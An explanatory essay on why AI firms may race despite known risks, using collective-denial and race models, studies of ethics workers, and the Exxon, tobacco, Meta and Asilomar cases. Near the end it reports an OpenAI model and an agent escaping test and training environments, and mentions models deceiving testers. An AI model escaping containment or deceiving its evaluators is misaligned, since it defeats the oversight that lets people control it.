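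Suppose that Omar, the engineer with the unvested shares, works at a company that is building a new AI model. With everyone working on it, each person will gain 10 points if it is safe and lose 10 if it is dangerous. One fifth of that gain or loss comes from a person's own work and four fifths from colleagues' work (α = 0.2). Each person who works on it also loses 1 point for the effort. Hope and dread count a quarter as much as the outcome itself (s = 0.25). Everyone starts out 80 per cent confident that the model is safe, and then a convincing study finds that it is dangerous. For simplicity, the example leaves out two details of Bénabou's model, a discount for future outcomes and a small penalty for suppressing bad news.

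If Omar's colleagues face the news, they stop work. Omar gets 0 points if he stops too. If he denies the news, he keeps working, which loses him 1 point now and 2 more later because of the harm his own work does, but he gains 2.5 points from hope in the meantime. His total is −0.5, so he is better off facing the news.

If his colleagues deny the news, he will lose 8 points through their work whatever he does. If he faces the truth, he loses another 2 from dreading that loss, for a total of −10. If he joins in the denial, he loses 1 point by working and 10 later, but gains 1.5 points of hope, for a total of −9.5, so he now does better to deny the news. He has less hope than before because someone who habitually explains away bad news can't fully trust his own optimism. He is again 80 per cent confident, so he expects to gain 6 points, not 10.

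| | Omar faces the news | Omar denies the news |
|---|---|---|
| Colleagues face it | **0** | −0.5 |
| Colleagues deny it | −10 | **−9.5** |

Everyone would be 9.5 points better off if they all faced the news, but once denial has set in, nobody gains by facing it alone. The same company, with the same people and the same study, could end up either facing the news or denying it.

Both patterns are possible only if colleagues' denial does enough harm. If q is the chance of good news, Bénabou's condition is

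(1 − q) × (θ if good − θ if bad) < (1 − α) × (−θ if bad).

In Omar's company the left side is 0.2 × 20 = 4 and the right side is 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the condition holds. With these numbers, both patterns can last if s, which measures how much people care about hope and dread, is between about 0.21 and 0.30. If people care less, they all face the news, and if they care more, they all deny it.

When Bénabou adds a hierarchy to his model, denial spreads mainly from bosses to employees. An employee can lose her job because her boss ignored bad news, but the boss loses little if one employee ignores it. The employee therefore has more reason to adopt her boss's view than the boss has to adopt hers. The model also explains why a group might protect dissenters in advance. Once bad news has arrived, everyone may prefer to silence the person who brings it. If they have already promised to let such people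 speak, denial is less attractive from the start because they know the truth will probably come out.

Bénabou thought collective denial was most likely with new and complex technologies that usually bring gains but have a small chance of disaster, and among people who can't easily leave. Frontier AI fits the first description. It fits the second in an unusual way, because an engineer can easily change employers but can't escape a global catastrophe, and nearly all of her risk of one comes from what other people do.

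The model shows that denial could spread like this among people who care enough about hope, but it can't show that any AI company is in denial. Bénabou knew of no formal study that had measured such thinking across a whole firm, and relied on case studies and official inquiries. The alarmed staff at Anthropic don't fit the model well. In the model, people who face the truth stop working, but these employees keep working despite saying that AI could kill everyone. They may have a good reason to stay, such as a belief that a less careful company would take Anthropic's place. Or they may accept the danger but be in denial about something else, such as how little difference their presence makes.

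### What stopped concerns from reaching decisions?

Researchers have interviewed many technology workers about what happens when they raise a concern. Much of this work is about fairness, privacy and whether people can understand an AI system's decisions, so it is indirect evidence about existential risk. But a warning about a dangerous model has to go through the same kinds of meetings and managers.

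*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) is based on interviews in late 2019 with 26 people at 19 organisations who worked on the responsible use of AI. Eleven of them volunteered for this work on top of their official jobs. Most organisations acted only under outside pressure, such as bad publicity. One person said that new problems prompted the question "Whose job is this?" Success was hard to prove because companies measured clicks, new users and revenue, none of which shows that a harm was prevented. Several people said that managers listened to them because they were senior. A less senior data scientist had seen ethical problems but struggled to get them discussed, and said that "more senior people are making the decisions".

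*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali and colleagues, 2023), a qualitative study of AI ethics workers, reached a similar conclusion. Companies had published principles but had not given these workers formal authority to apply them. The workers had to rely on charm and persuasion in organisations that put products and performance figures first, often at some risk to their careers.

Ethics workers might exaggerate such problems, since they would benefit from having more power. Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) avoided this risk in *It's about power* by studying software engineers in general. They surveyed 115 people and interviewed 21, across five continents, and let them name their own concerns instead of asking about a fixed list of principles. The concerns ranged from simple bugs to whether a whole industry should exist. Many of the engineers could see a problem but lacked the power to fix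 it.

Product managers have more influence over what a company releases, but they may not think ethical problems are theirs to solve. Those interviewed for *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025) often assumed that a specialist ethics or compliance team was dealing with such questions. They relied on other teams to alert them to problems, and if anyone did raise a concern, they tended to leave the decision to more senior managers. A product manager may therefore expect the ethics team to stop a dangerous release, even though the ethics workers said they could only give advice.

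The situation has improved since the earliest of these interviews. Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 studies of people in industry, published between 2019 and August 2025. More companies now have formal policies, dedicated staff and review boards, and employees who had never heard of fairness-testing tools have begun to use them routinely. But more than 120 of the 161 studies reported that companies often gave this work a lower priority than other AI development. Evaluators had to work to product teams' schedules, so they sometimes ran only superficial tests. Managers resisted when the work would cost money or delay a launch.

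Language was another obstacle, because engineers often hadn't learned to explain test results to managers or lawyers, and policy staff struggled to turn principles into instructions that an engineer could follow. The Challenger inquiry similarly misread NASA's technical terms. A report can reach the right person and still fail if she doesn't understand how serious the danger is.

These figures have limits. Deng and colleagues counted studies that mentioned a problem, not companies that had it. The typical interview study had 27 participants, and nine of the 161 papers included people from Asia. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, though their conclusions are unfavorable to the industry. Safety researchers at a frontier company may also have more influence than a volunteer checking a shopping website for bias, particularly if the founders share their fears.

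Some concerns are never raised, because nobody's job includes thinking about where the whole project is heading. Hinton complained to Rogelberg about researchers' "little goals", such as making a computer recognise what is in an image. Physicists had a similar experience with the atomic bomb. According to Ethics Unwrapped, J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that designed it, said that when people see something "technically sweet" they go ahead, and argue about what to do with it only after it works.

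Engineers have good reason to pursue small goals, because almost all difficult work depends on people who concentrate on one part of it. But a company can miss a danger when everyone assumes that somebody else is considering the whole. Hinton's description also seems out of date for the frontier companies whose researchers told Field and colleagues that they regularly discussed automated AI research at work.

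### Do too few people decide?

Some critics think the industry is more likely to miss dangers because a few executives and their senior staff make choices that could affect billions of people. Many of them trained in computer science, built their careers in the same part of California and have worked with one another, so they may overlook the same things. They are also far from some of the people who would be harmed, and would keep their own incomes if AI replaced call-centre workers in Manila, for example.

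The critics add that people mistake technical skill for knowledge of society. Someone who has built a remarkable AI model may know no more about labour markets or how democracies fail than other well-read people, but politicians and journalists ask for his predictions anyway. Economists and political scientists who could correct him usually can't examine the unreleased models he bases his claims on.

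Some evidence supports parts of this argument. *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), a survey of 217 software practitioners, found that women, people of colour and disabled people reported ethical concerns more often than others did, so a workforce with few of them may notice fewer ethical problems. Deng and colleagues found that companies increasingly consult users, but mostly after settling a product's main features. Outside experts are expensive and short of time. Workers who label training data may notice bias in their instructions but have few ways to tell the company.

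How much outsiders would help depends on the danger. They could add a lot on jobs or the concentration of power, where a trade unionist or a historian may know things that an engineer doesn't. They would probably add less on loss of control, since a labour economist, for example, might not spot a deceptive model. Narrow technical specialists saw the danger from Challenger's O-rings, which a labour economist would not have spotted, and NASA's mistake was to give the specialists' judgement too little weight.

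AI leaders with similar backgrounds still disagree about its dangers. Hinton and LeCun disagree about the risk of extinction, and Amodei and Zuckerberg disagree about whether competition will keep AI safe. Concentrating decisions among a few people could even make restraint easier, since six executives can agree to slow down more easily than six hundred.

Large companies can also afford safety teams. Studies reviewed by Deng and colleagues found that start-ups had more trouble than big companies supporting responsible AI work, because they were struggling to survive and had no staff to spare. Breaking up the frontier companies might therefore spread power more widely but leave each company with less money for testing.

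Some leaders of AI companies have raised the long-term risks themselves, as they did in the 2023 statement on extinction, so their companies can hardly be unaware of them. But Ethics Unwrapped noted in early 2025 that most of the companies had since moved from warning about AI to promoting its benefits, and that nearly half of OpenAI's safety staff had left. One of them, Jan Leike, said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI's leaders knew the argument for existential risk throughout this period, but that was evidently not enough to satisfy the people they had hired to work on it.

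A safety team is not enough either, since NASA had several safety organisations before both accidents. The team needs the means to run its own tests and the attention of someone who can stop a launch. Participants in a workshop run by Rakova and colleagues wanted to go further and give some employees and committees a veto over AI systems that no other consideration could override. Product teams would then have to show that a model was safe, whereas the night before Challenger's launch, engineers had to show that the shuttle was unsafe. However, a cautious committee could block useful models on weak evidence. The political scientist Todd La Porte, writing in the same NASA volume as Vaughan, argues that because a shuttle that never launches is also a failure, organisations doing dangerous work must pursue production as seriously as safety.

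## What did companies know in earlier industries?

At NASA, the engineers' doubts about the O-rings never reached the top administrators in a form that conveyed the danger. In contrast, records from oil, tobacco and social media companies show that their researchers found signs of harm and told senior people, while the companies reassured the public or cast doubt on the evidence. A court has confirmed this account for tobacco, but ExxonMobil and Meta dispute the claims about them.

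### Exxon's climate forecasts

In July 1977 James Black, a scientist at the oil company Exxon, briefed its management committee on the greenhouse effect. One of his graphs showed carbon dioxide making the Earth hotter than at any time in at least 150,000 years. In 1982 a briefing marked as proprietary, which included the company's own forecast of global warming, circulated widely among its managers.

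Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023), in *Assessing ExxonMobil’s global warming projections*, checked how accurate such forecasts were. They searched 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers by company scientists and found 16 temperature projections from 1977 to 2003. Twelve came from models that the scientists had built or run themselves, usually with academics. The other four were outside researchers' projections that company scientists had reported.

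The company's 16 projections averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade, and 18 academic and government projections from about the same period averaged 0.19°C. Ten of the company's 16 matched the warming that followed, within the margin of error. Twelve matched after an adjustment for differences between the carbon dioxide levels the scientists had assumed and the actual levels.

A projection with a wide margin of error is more likely to match the warming that occurred, so Supran and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score. A perfect forecast scores 100 per cent, and one that does no better than assuming no warming scores zero. If the world warmed by 0.20°C per decade and a model had predicted 0.15°C, its error would be a quarter of the error from assuming no warming, so it would score 75 per cent. The company's projections averaged 67 per cent and the outsiders' averaged 69 per cent.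 The company's earliest projection, from 1977, was much too high.

In public, Exxon stressed doubt about climate science. A 1988 internal memo set out a strategy to "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions". In 1999 the chief executive, Lee Raymond, said that climate projections rested on "completely unproven climate models, or, more often, sheer speculation". His successor, Rex Tillerson, said in 2015 that nobody really knew how the effects of 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would differ from those of 450, because "the models simply are not that good". Exxon's 1982 forecast implied that the higher concentration would cause 1.3°C more warming. Outsiders learned about the early research in 2015, when investigative journalists published company documents.

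ExxonMobil replies that people who say "Exxon knew" are wrong and have recast honest internal debates as a disinformation campaign. It points to a New York judge's 2019 ruling that the state had failed to prove the company misled investors. But that case was about how Exxon had accounted for the future costs of climate rules, not its early science, and the judge wrote that he was not absolving the company of responsibility for contributing to climate change. The critics Supran and Oreskes have interests too, as they have given expert input to some of the lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns for investors to sell oil company shares. That is a reason to be careful with their judgements about what was misleading, though anyone can check the forecasts against the temperature record.

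Academic scientists knew as much about global warming as Exxon did. Five of the 12 documents containing projections were published papers, and the NASA scientist James Hansen presented his own forecasts to Congress in 1988. But the public did not know that Exxon's own scientists agreed with the researchers whose models its chief executive dismissed.

### What tobacco companies knew about cancer and nicotine

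In 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at the cigarette maker R.J. Reynolds, reviewed the published research for his employer and concluded that it tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. The following January the main American tobacco companies placed an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers, saying they believed their products were not injurious to health.

Some tobacco companies recognized that nicotine was addictive well before public health authorities did. Addison Yeaman, the chief lawyer of Brown & Williamson, wrote in an internal memo in 1963, "We are, then, in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". The US Surgeon General did not reach the same conclusion until 1988. In 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they believed nicotine was not addictive.

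That year, copies of Brown & Williamson's files that a paralegal had stolen reached the press and a university researcher. Lawsuits later forced the industry to release millions of pages of documents. In 2006, federal judge Gladys Kessler found that the companies had committed fraud by denying for decades what they knew about smoking. An appeals court upheld most of the ruling.

### Meta's research on teenagers

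Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is the most recent case and the hardest to judge. An internal slide from 2019 read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls". Frances Haugen, a former product manager, copied the slide and thousands of other pages, and The Wall Street Journal reported on them in 2021. Meta answered that the figure covered only girls who already had such issues, and that on 11 of the 12 problems in the survey, more of the girls who struggled said Instagram helped than said it made things worse. The survey relied on what teenagers believed had affected them, so it could not show that Instagram was the cause.

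Another project came closer to testing whether Meta's services caused harm. Project Mercury began in 2019, according to Morris in *Allegations against Meta*. Meta worked with the survey firm Nielsen to examine what happened when people stopped using its services. People who left Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to internal documents quoted in KSL's *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, court filings allege*. American school districts suing Meta allege that it then ended the project and blamed the result on negative media coverage, although staff privately told Nick Clegg, its head of global public policy, that the findings were valid. They also allege that one employee compared keeping quiet about the findings to the behaviour of tobacco companies, and that Meta later told Congress it had no way to quantify whether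 its products harmed teenage girls.

Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman quoted by Legal Reader, gave a different reason for stopping. He said that Mercury was a pilot to find out whether the researchers could overcome expectation effects, and that they couldn't. A person who has heard that Facebook is bad for her may feel better after quitting because she expects to. This is a serious objection, but it applies to nearly any such experiment, because participants know whether they have quit. The economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks in 2018 and found that their well-being improved by about a tenth of a standard deviation, which is small. Mercury therefore gave Meta a reason to investigate further but didn't prove severe harm. It is unknown whether Meta would also have dropped the project if the pilot had made Facebook look good.

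The warnings reached senior people at Meta. In 2021 Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director who had returned as a consultant, emailed Mark Zuckerberg and other executives about a survey in which 13 per cent of users aged 13 to 15 reported unwanted sexual advances on Instagram within the past week. Béjar says Zuckerberg never replied. The Washington State Attorney General, one of dozens who sued in 2023, accused Meta of ignoring repeated warnings from employees and researchers. According to the states' complaint, Zuckerberg overruled staff who wanted to ban image filters that imitate plastic surgery, writing that he had seen no data showing they did harm.

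### What the courts decided about Meta

In March 2026 a New Mexico jury compared Meta's internal correspondence with public statements about safety by Zuckerberg and Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. The jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million, far less than the $2.2 billion prosecutors wanted. According to DW, Meta said that it would appeal and that it was open about how hard it is to find harmful content.

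A Los Angeles jury held Meta and Google liable for harming a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. The judge refused to overturn the $6 million award (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*), and Meta appealed in July (ABC News, 2026, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*). A Florida teenager dropped his claim against Meta days before trial, after YouTube, TikTok and Snap had settled with him (Constantin, 2026, *Meta avoids second social media addiction trial as teenage plaintiff drops case*). Another teenager settled with Meta during her trial in October (Claims Journal, 2026, *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression*).

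The largest case about young users ended in August 2026, in the second week of a trial in Oakland. Meta agreed to pay 47 states and several territories at least $12.1 billion over ten years, plus $5 billion if rival platforms adopt similar protections (the Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion*, 2026). The minimum is about $1.2 billion a year, or 0.6 per cent of the company's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. Meta must also set daily time limits for users under 18, ban cosmetic-surgery filters for them and accept an independent auditor (the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta*, 2026). The judge approved the deal (Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*).

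Meta's $17 billion settlement with states does not establish that the allegations were true. Newsday's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) reports that Mosseri had begun defending the company's record in court when the settlement was announced, and that Zuckerberg had not yet testified. Meta (2026) described the agreement as building on its long-standing efforts to support teenagers. In October, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $25 billion, but for misleading consumers about privacy, according to Global News' *Meta ordered to pay US$25B after jury says it misled consumers* (2026).

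### How typical are these companies?

In each case some staff saw evidence of harm years before the public learned that they had. At Exxon and the tobacco companies, the knowledge reached people with the authority to act on it, and those people used some of that authority to promote doubt. If the plaintiffs are right, the same is broadly true of Meta. Outsiders found out through leaks, journalism and lawsuits, often after a long delay:

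| Internal finding | Year | Year it became public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| R.J. Reynolds: smoking and lung cancer | 1953 | 1990s | About 40 years |
| Exxon: global warming | 1977 | 2015 | 38 years |
| Meta: Instagram and body image | 2019 | 2021 | 2 years |
| Meta: effects of leaving Facebook | 2020 | 2025 | 5 years |

These companies are well known because their conduct ended in scandal, so they are weak evidence of how companies usually behave. Suppose scientists at 100 companies each discover a serious danger, and 90 of the companies withdraw or redesign the product while ten conceal the problem. Journalists and lawyers will mostly investigate the ten. A historian who studies the famous cases will find concealment in all of them, even though 90 of the 100 companies acted well.

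The documents were selected in a similar way. Plaintiffs' lawyers search millions of emails for the most damaging ones, and Meta has accused them of relying on "cherry-picked quotes". Few people would now be reading Black's briefing if the world had not warmed. And some companies miss a danger because their staff don't see it. The mortgage managers who bought second homes before the 2008 crash, for example, seem not to have expected it.

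### The biologists who stopped

When molecular biologists learned to join DNA from different species in the 1970s, they acted early on the risks. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put genes from a virus that causes tumours in animals into bacteria that can live in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after another biologist, Robert Pollack, called him in 1971 to ask what would happen if the bacteria escaped.

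In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment: putting genes for antibiotic resistance or toxins into bacteria that lacked them, and joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. The following February, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to the risk, with the most dangerous experiments still off limits. In 1976 the US government turned their recommendations into rules for the research it funded.

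When the biologists paused their research, nobody had been hurt and the danger was hypothetical. It later seemed much smaller than they had feared, and the government relaxed the rules. The pause shows that experts can act on a forecast even when it delays their own work, but these biologists had advantages that AI companies lack. Most were academics who depended on public grants, so the main funder could enforce the rules. They gave up months of research, not billions of dollars in revenue, and the modern biotechnology industry barely existed. Critics have complained that the scientists limited the discussion to laboratory safety and left out biological weapons and the wider public.

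### How AI companies differ

Raymond told the public that the science was too uncertain to justify drastic measures. By contrast, the heads of several AI companies publicly warn that AI could be catastrophic, so an internal memo with the same warning would reveal little new.

A company can be frank about a general danger, however, and still hide a particular finding. The New Mexico jury considered whether specific statements about safety had misled people, and did not have to decide whether Meta had ever admitted that social media carries risks. An AI company could similarly warn about superintelligence in an essay while describing a model as safe despite a worrying test result. Outsiders may struggle to spot this, because they can't examine unreleased models. In this respect AI companies are more like Meta, which had data about its users that nobody else could see, than like Exxon, whose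 forecasts academics reproduced.

The evidence for the worst harms from AI is also weaker. By the 1950s researchers could count lung cancer deaths among smokers and non-smokers. Exxon is a closer comparison because in 1977 its scientists were forecasting a harm that nobody had yet detected. They expected it to become detectable around 2000, and it did slightly earlier. But their forecasts rested on well-measured physics, and their average forecast was uncertain by about 21 per cent either way. The superforecasters' estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction differs from Evan Hubinger's by a factor of more than 20. An AI executive therefore has better grounds for rejecting the higher figure than a tobacco executive had for rejecting the cancer statistics.

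Waiting for data showing harm, as in Zuckerberg's reported answer about the plastic surgery filters, can be reasonable when a product is easy to change and the damage is limited. If the danger is a loss of control that people can't reverse, the data would arrive too late. The biologists did not wait for such data. Some warning signs in AI can be measured now, such as how often a model deceives its testers, and a company could not justify ignoring those results by saying that extinction is speculative.

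AI executives would also suffer the worst outcome, human extinction, whereas a tobacco executive could choose not to smoke and a social media executive could keep his children off Instagram. This gives chief executives, though hardly ordinary engineers, a stronger motive for caution than their counterparts had in the earlier industries. That motive doesn't apply to every long-term risk. If AI put millions of people out of work or concentrated power in a few companies, their executives might become richer.

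Meta's history also counts against Zuckerberg's argument that AI companies will make their systems safe because they need to keep users. Teenagers kept using Instagram while telling Meta's researchers that it made them feel worse about their bodies. People may keep using a harmful product if the harm is gradual, if they can't tell what is causing it or if all their friends use it.

The delays in the table would matter more for AI. Smokers and teenage Instagram users suffered while companies kept their findings private, but governments could still tax cigarettes or limit screen time afterwards. Frontier AI companies release new models every few months. Even if outsiders learned of a dangerous test result as quickly as they learned about Instagram and body image, the model would already be two years old, and its successors might be doing much of the company's research.

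## If companies understand the danger, why do they carry on?

Exxon defended its business by disputing climate forecasts, but the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI accept that their technology could cause a catastrophe and build it anyway. Biased beliefs and poor reporting lines may explain part of this. But competition could produce the same behaviour even in companies whose leaders are well informed and honest.

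### Two companies and one prize

Two imaginary companies, Alder and Birch, are each building a more powerful AI, and each must choose whether to be careful or fast. They are competing for a prize worth 100, which they split evenly if they make the same choice. If only one is fast, it gets 90 and the other gets 10. The chance of a catastrophe is 2 per cent if both are careful, 6 per cent if only one is fast and 10 per cent if both are. In a catastrophe, nobody gets the prize and each company loses 200.

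If both are careful, each can expect

0.98 × 50 − 0.02 × 200 = 45.

If Alder alone goes fast, it can expect 0.94 × 90 − 0.06 × 200 = 72.6, while Birch can expect 0.94 × 10 − 0.06 × 200 = −2.6. If both go fast, each can expect 0.90 × 50 − 0.10 × 200 = 25.

| | Birch is careful | Birch is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Alder is careful | 45 each | Alder −2.6, Birch 72.6 |
| Alder is fast | Alder 72.6, Birch −2.6 | 25 each |

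Alder does better by going fast whatever Birch does. It expects 25 rather than −2.6 if Birch goes fast, and 72.6 rather than 45 if Birch doesn't. Birch is in the same position, so both go fast and expect 25 each, instead of the 45 each they would expect if neither did. A catastrophe also becomes five times as likely. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a term that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applied to the real companies in 2026. Alder and Birch already know every number in the table, so teaching them about the risk would not change their choices.

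A larger loss would change their choice. Going fast adds 35.6 to what a company can expect from the prize and 4 percentage points to the risk, so being careful pays only if the company counts its loss in a catastrophe at more than

35.6 ÷ 0.04 = 890.

Alder counts only 200. The public might lose 10,000, but most of that is an externality, a cost that falls on people other than those who decide on an activity and profit from it. Liability law could make Alder pay for some of the damage.

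Still, 890 is far below 10,000. Alder would become careful if its leaders gave the public's loss just 7 per cent of the weight they give their own. AI executives generally say they give it much more weight than that. If they mean it, they must be racing for some other reason.

Each executive may think his own haste adds little to the danger. If each fast company added one percentage point of risk instead of four, Alder would have to count its loss at more than 3,830 before caution became the better choice. So a chief executive can put the total risk at 25 per cent, as Dario Amodei does, and still race if he thinks most of that risk would exist without his company. To understand his decision, one would have to ask how much risk his company adds, and surveys about the chance of extinction don't include that question.

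The dilemma also depends on the winner taking most of the prize. If a company that was fast while the other was careful got 60 instead of 90, each company would do better to be careful whatever the other did. A company therefore has less reason to race if it expects several rivals to sell similar models than if it expects whoever builds superintelligence first to keep the lead for good.

Companies also compete more than once. Suppose Alder and Birch race repeatedly, can see what the other did, and each agree to be careful for as long as the other is. A company that breaks the agreement gets 72.6 once and 25 in every later round, while one that keeps it gets 45 in every round. Keeping it is the better choice if there is at least a 58 per cent chance of another round (ignoring the chance that a catastrophe ends the game). But a company that expects automated AI research to decide the contest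 for good may think that this round is the last, so the people who take an intelligence explosion most seriously would have the least reason to trust an informal agreement.

### "Racing to the precipice"

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), written for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and later published in *AI & Society* (2016), presents a more general model. Any number of teams can compete, and each decides exactly how careful to be.

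Each team has a capability, *c*, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum called µ (mu). It chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Then

score = c − s,

and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, where *s* is the winner's safety level. The other teams' precautions make no difference to the outcome.

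A team receives a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose enmity is 1 and everyone knows that the leading team is 0.3 ahead of the next. If the leader sets its safety at 0.5, the second team can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2. That gives the second team almost a 20 per cent chance of success, which is better than getting nothing if the leader wins. The leader therefore has to cut its own safety to 0.3, where overtaking it is no longer worthwhile. The chance of disaster is then 70 per cent, although the leader would have preferred to be safer. In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

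Knowing more about rivals can therefore make a race more dangerous. These chances of disaster come from the paper's formulas, with µ set at 2:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

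A team that knows nothing about its position in the race gains little by reducing safety. In a two-team race, reducing safety by 0.1 would raise its chance of winning by 5 percentage points, but would make the AI more dangerous in the half of races it would have won anyway. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to take that risk. Teams that know they are almost level drive each other to reduce safety.

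The table also shows that hostility increases the danger, as does adding teams in most cases. Armstrong and colleagues suggested that teams could build trust, share discoveries or merge. They also noted exceptions to the result about information. If capability matters little and enmity is low, a race in which everyone knows everything can be safer than one in which each team knows only its own strength. Secrecy can also damage the trust that an agreement needs.

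The model makes the strong assumptions that there is a single race with a single winner, that there is no regulator, and that any safety work slows a team down. Early readers objected, much as Mark Zuckerberg argues, that a team may need some safety work to build anything useful. To the extent that this is true, the pressure to cut corners is weaker than in the model.

Another assumption, that the teams know exactly how much risk they are taking, makes the model too optimistic. Real companies disagree about the risk. If precautions slow a company down, the one that most underestimates the danger will tend to take the fewest and so have the best chance of winning. Because the percentages depend on these assumptions, they can't be used to estimate the risk from real companies. The model is more useful for showing which changes make a race safer.

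### "If we don't, someone less careful will"

People who accept the danger often defend their work by arguing that someone less careful would otherwise do it. They could be right, but only if their company behaves differently from the one that would replace it. If Alder is careful and Birch is fast, the chance of a catastrophe is 6 per cent, and it would rise to 10 per cent if a fast company replaced Alder. But Alder's expected payoff is −2.6 if it stays careful and 25 if it speeds up, so it has an incentive to speed up. If it does, the chance is 10 per cent with or without Alder.

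Amodei gives the best defence of the argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he says that Anthropic can also change how its rivals behave. He calls this the "Race to the Top" and denies that it means building safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. Anthropic publishes its safety methods, and other companies can adopt them. Good practices attract researchers, so rivals have to match them. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that after a few such conversations, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

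There is some evidence that AI companies copy each other's safety practices. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety frameworks after Anthropic did. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and Amodei notes that the White House accord later that month advocated similar steps across the industry. But these practices cost much less than holding back a profitable model, so rivals may copy them without taking more expensive precautions.

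Amodei also admits to "a real tension", because a leading company can influence the others more, but its lead also speeds up the whole field. He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy despite mistakes, and says the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead. He also says it would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely, but the people making that decision would have much to gain from carrying on.

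The main objection is that almost every company can argue that someone less careful would build AI anyway. Of five companies, four can truthfully point to a less careful one. If those four build AI for that reason, all five end up racing. If the four had stayed out, the fifth would have had no one to race and could have taken its time. Each company may be right about its own choice, even though their choices together make everyone less safe.

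Concern about AI has helped to add three companies to the race to build it. OpenAI's founders started it in 2015 partly because they didn't trust Google to develop AI safely. Similar doubts about OpenAI later helped to prompt the founding of Anthropic. Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, had also warned about AI before he started xAI. He decided that it was happening whether he took part or not, and *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes him as saying, "I'd rather be a participant".

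*Making Sense of the Death Race* treats such incentives as only part of the explanation, and suggests that AI researchers have become used to risks that other engineers would refuse. Bridge engineers generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years, whereas Amodei has put the chance of a catastrophe for civilisation at 10 to 25 per cent. Amodei thinks it is a mistake to treat that risk as a matter of chance, because developers' choices can make it very small. An engineer could say the same about a badly designed bridge, but she would fix the design before opening it to traffic. AI companies release models while they are still working out how to control them, and competition limits how long they can wait.

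### Who will slow down first?

In its 2023 safety framework, Anthropic committed to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind, even if competitors continued. It dropped that commitment in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping would not help anyone while competitors went ahead. The company also argued that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It kept a narrower promise to delay development if it led the field and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

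The first part of this reasoning is the prisoner's dilemma. The claim that a lone pause could make everyone less safe goes further, because in the invented example one careful company reduces the risk even if its rival stays fast. A lone pause could still make everyone less safe if the company that paused lost its best researchers and its influence, but not if rivals slowed down once Anthropic stopped competing with them. Anthropic can't be sure which would happen without pausing.

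On 4 June Anthropic became the first frontier company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios. It also disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the company's internal code, and warned that AI might soon be able to build its successors without meaningful human oversight. A company in a prisoner's dilemma would behave like this, refusing to be careful alone but asking for an agreement that binds everyone. A company that wanted to look careful without giving anything up might do the same, because such an agreement may never come. Employees of several companies made a similar request in the July statement "Pacing the Frontier".

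OpenAI has slowed down alone, at least for a time. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment. OpenAI says it also paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, at "a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a training environment.

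The payoff example allows for this. If an accident convinced Alder that each fast company adds 15 percentage points of risk instead of four, it would be better off being careful, even though it counts its own loss at only 200. OpenAI's pauses may also have been less of a sacrifice than they seemed. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that in September the company was so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month service. Chips that aren't training a new model could serve existing customers, though whether this affected OpenAI's decision is unknown. Around the same time, Sam Altman told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals.

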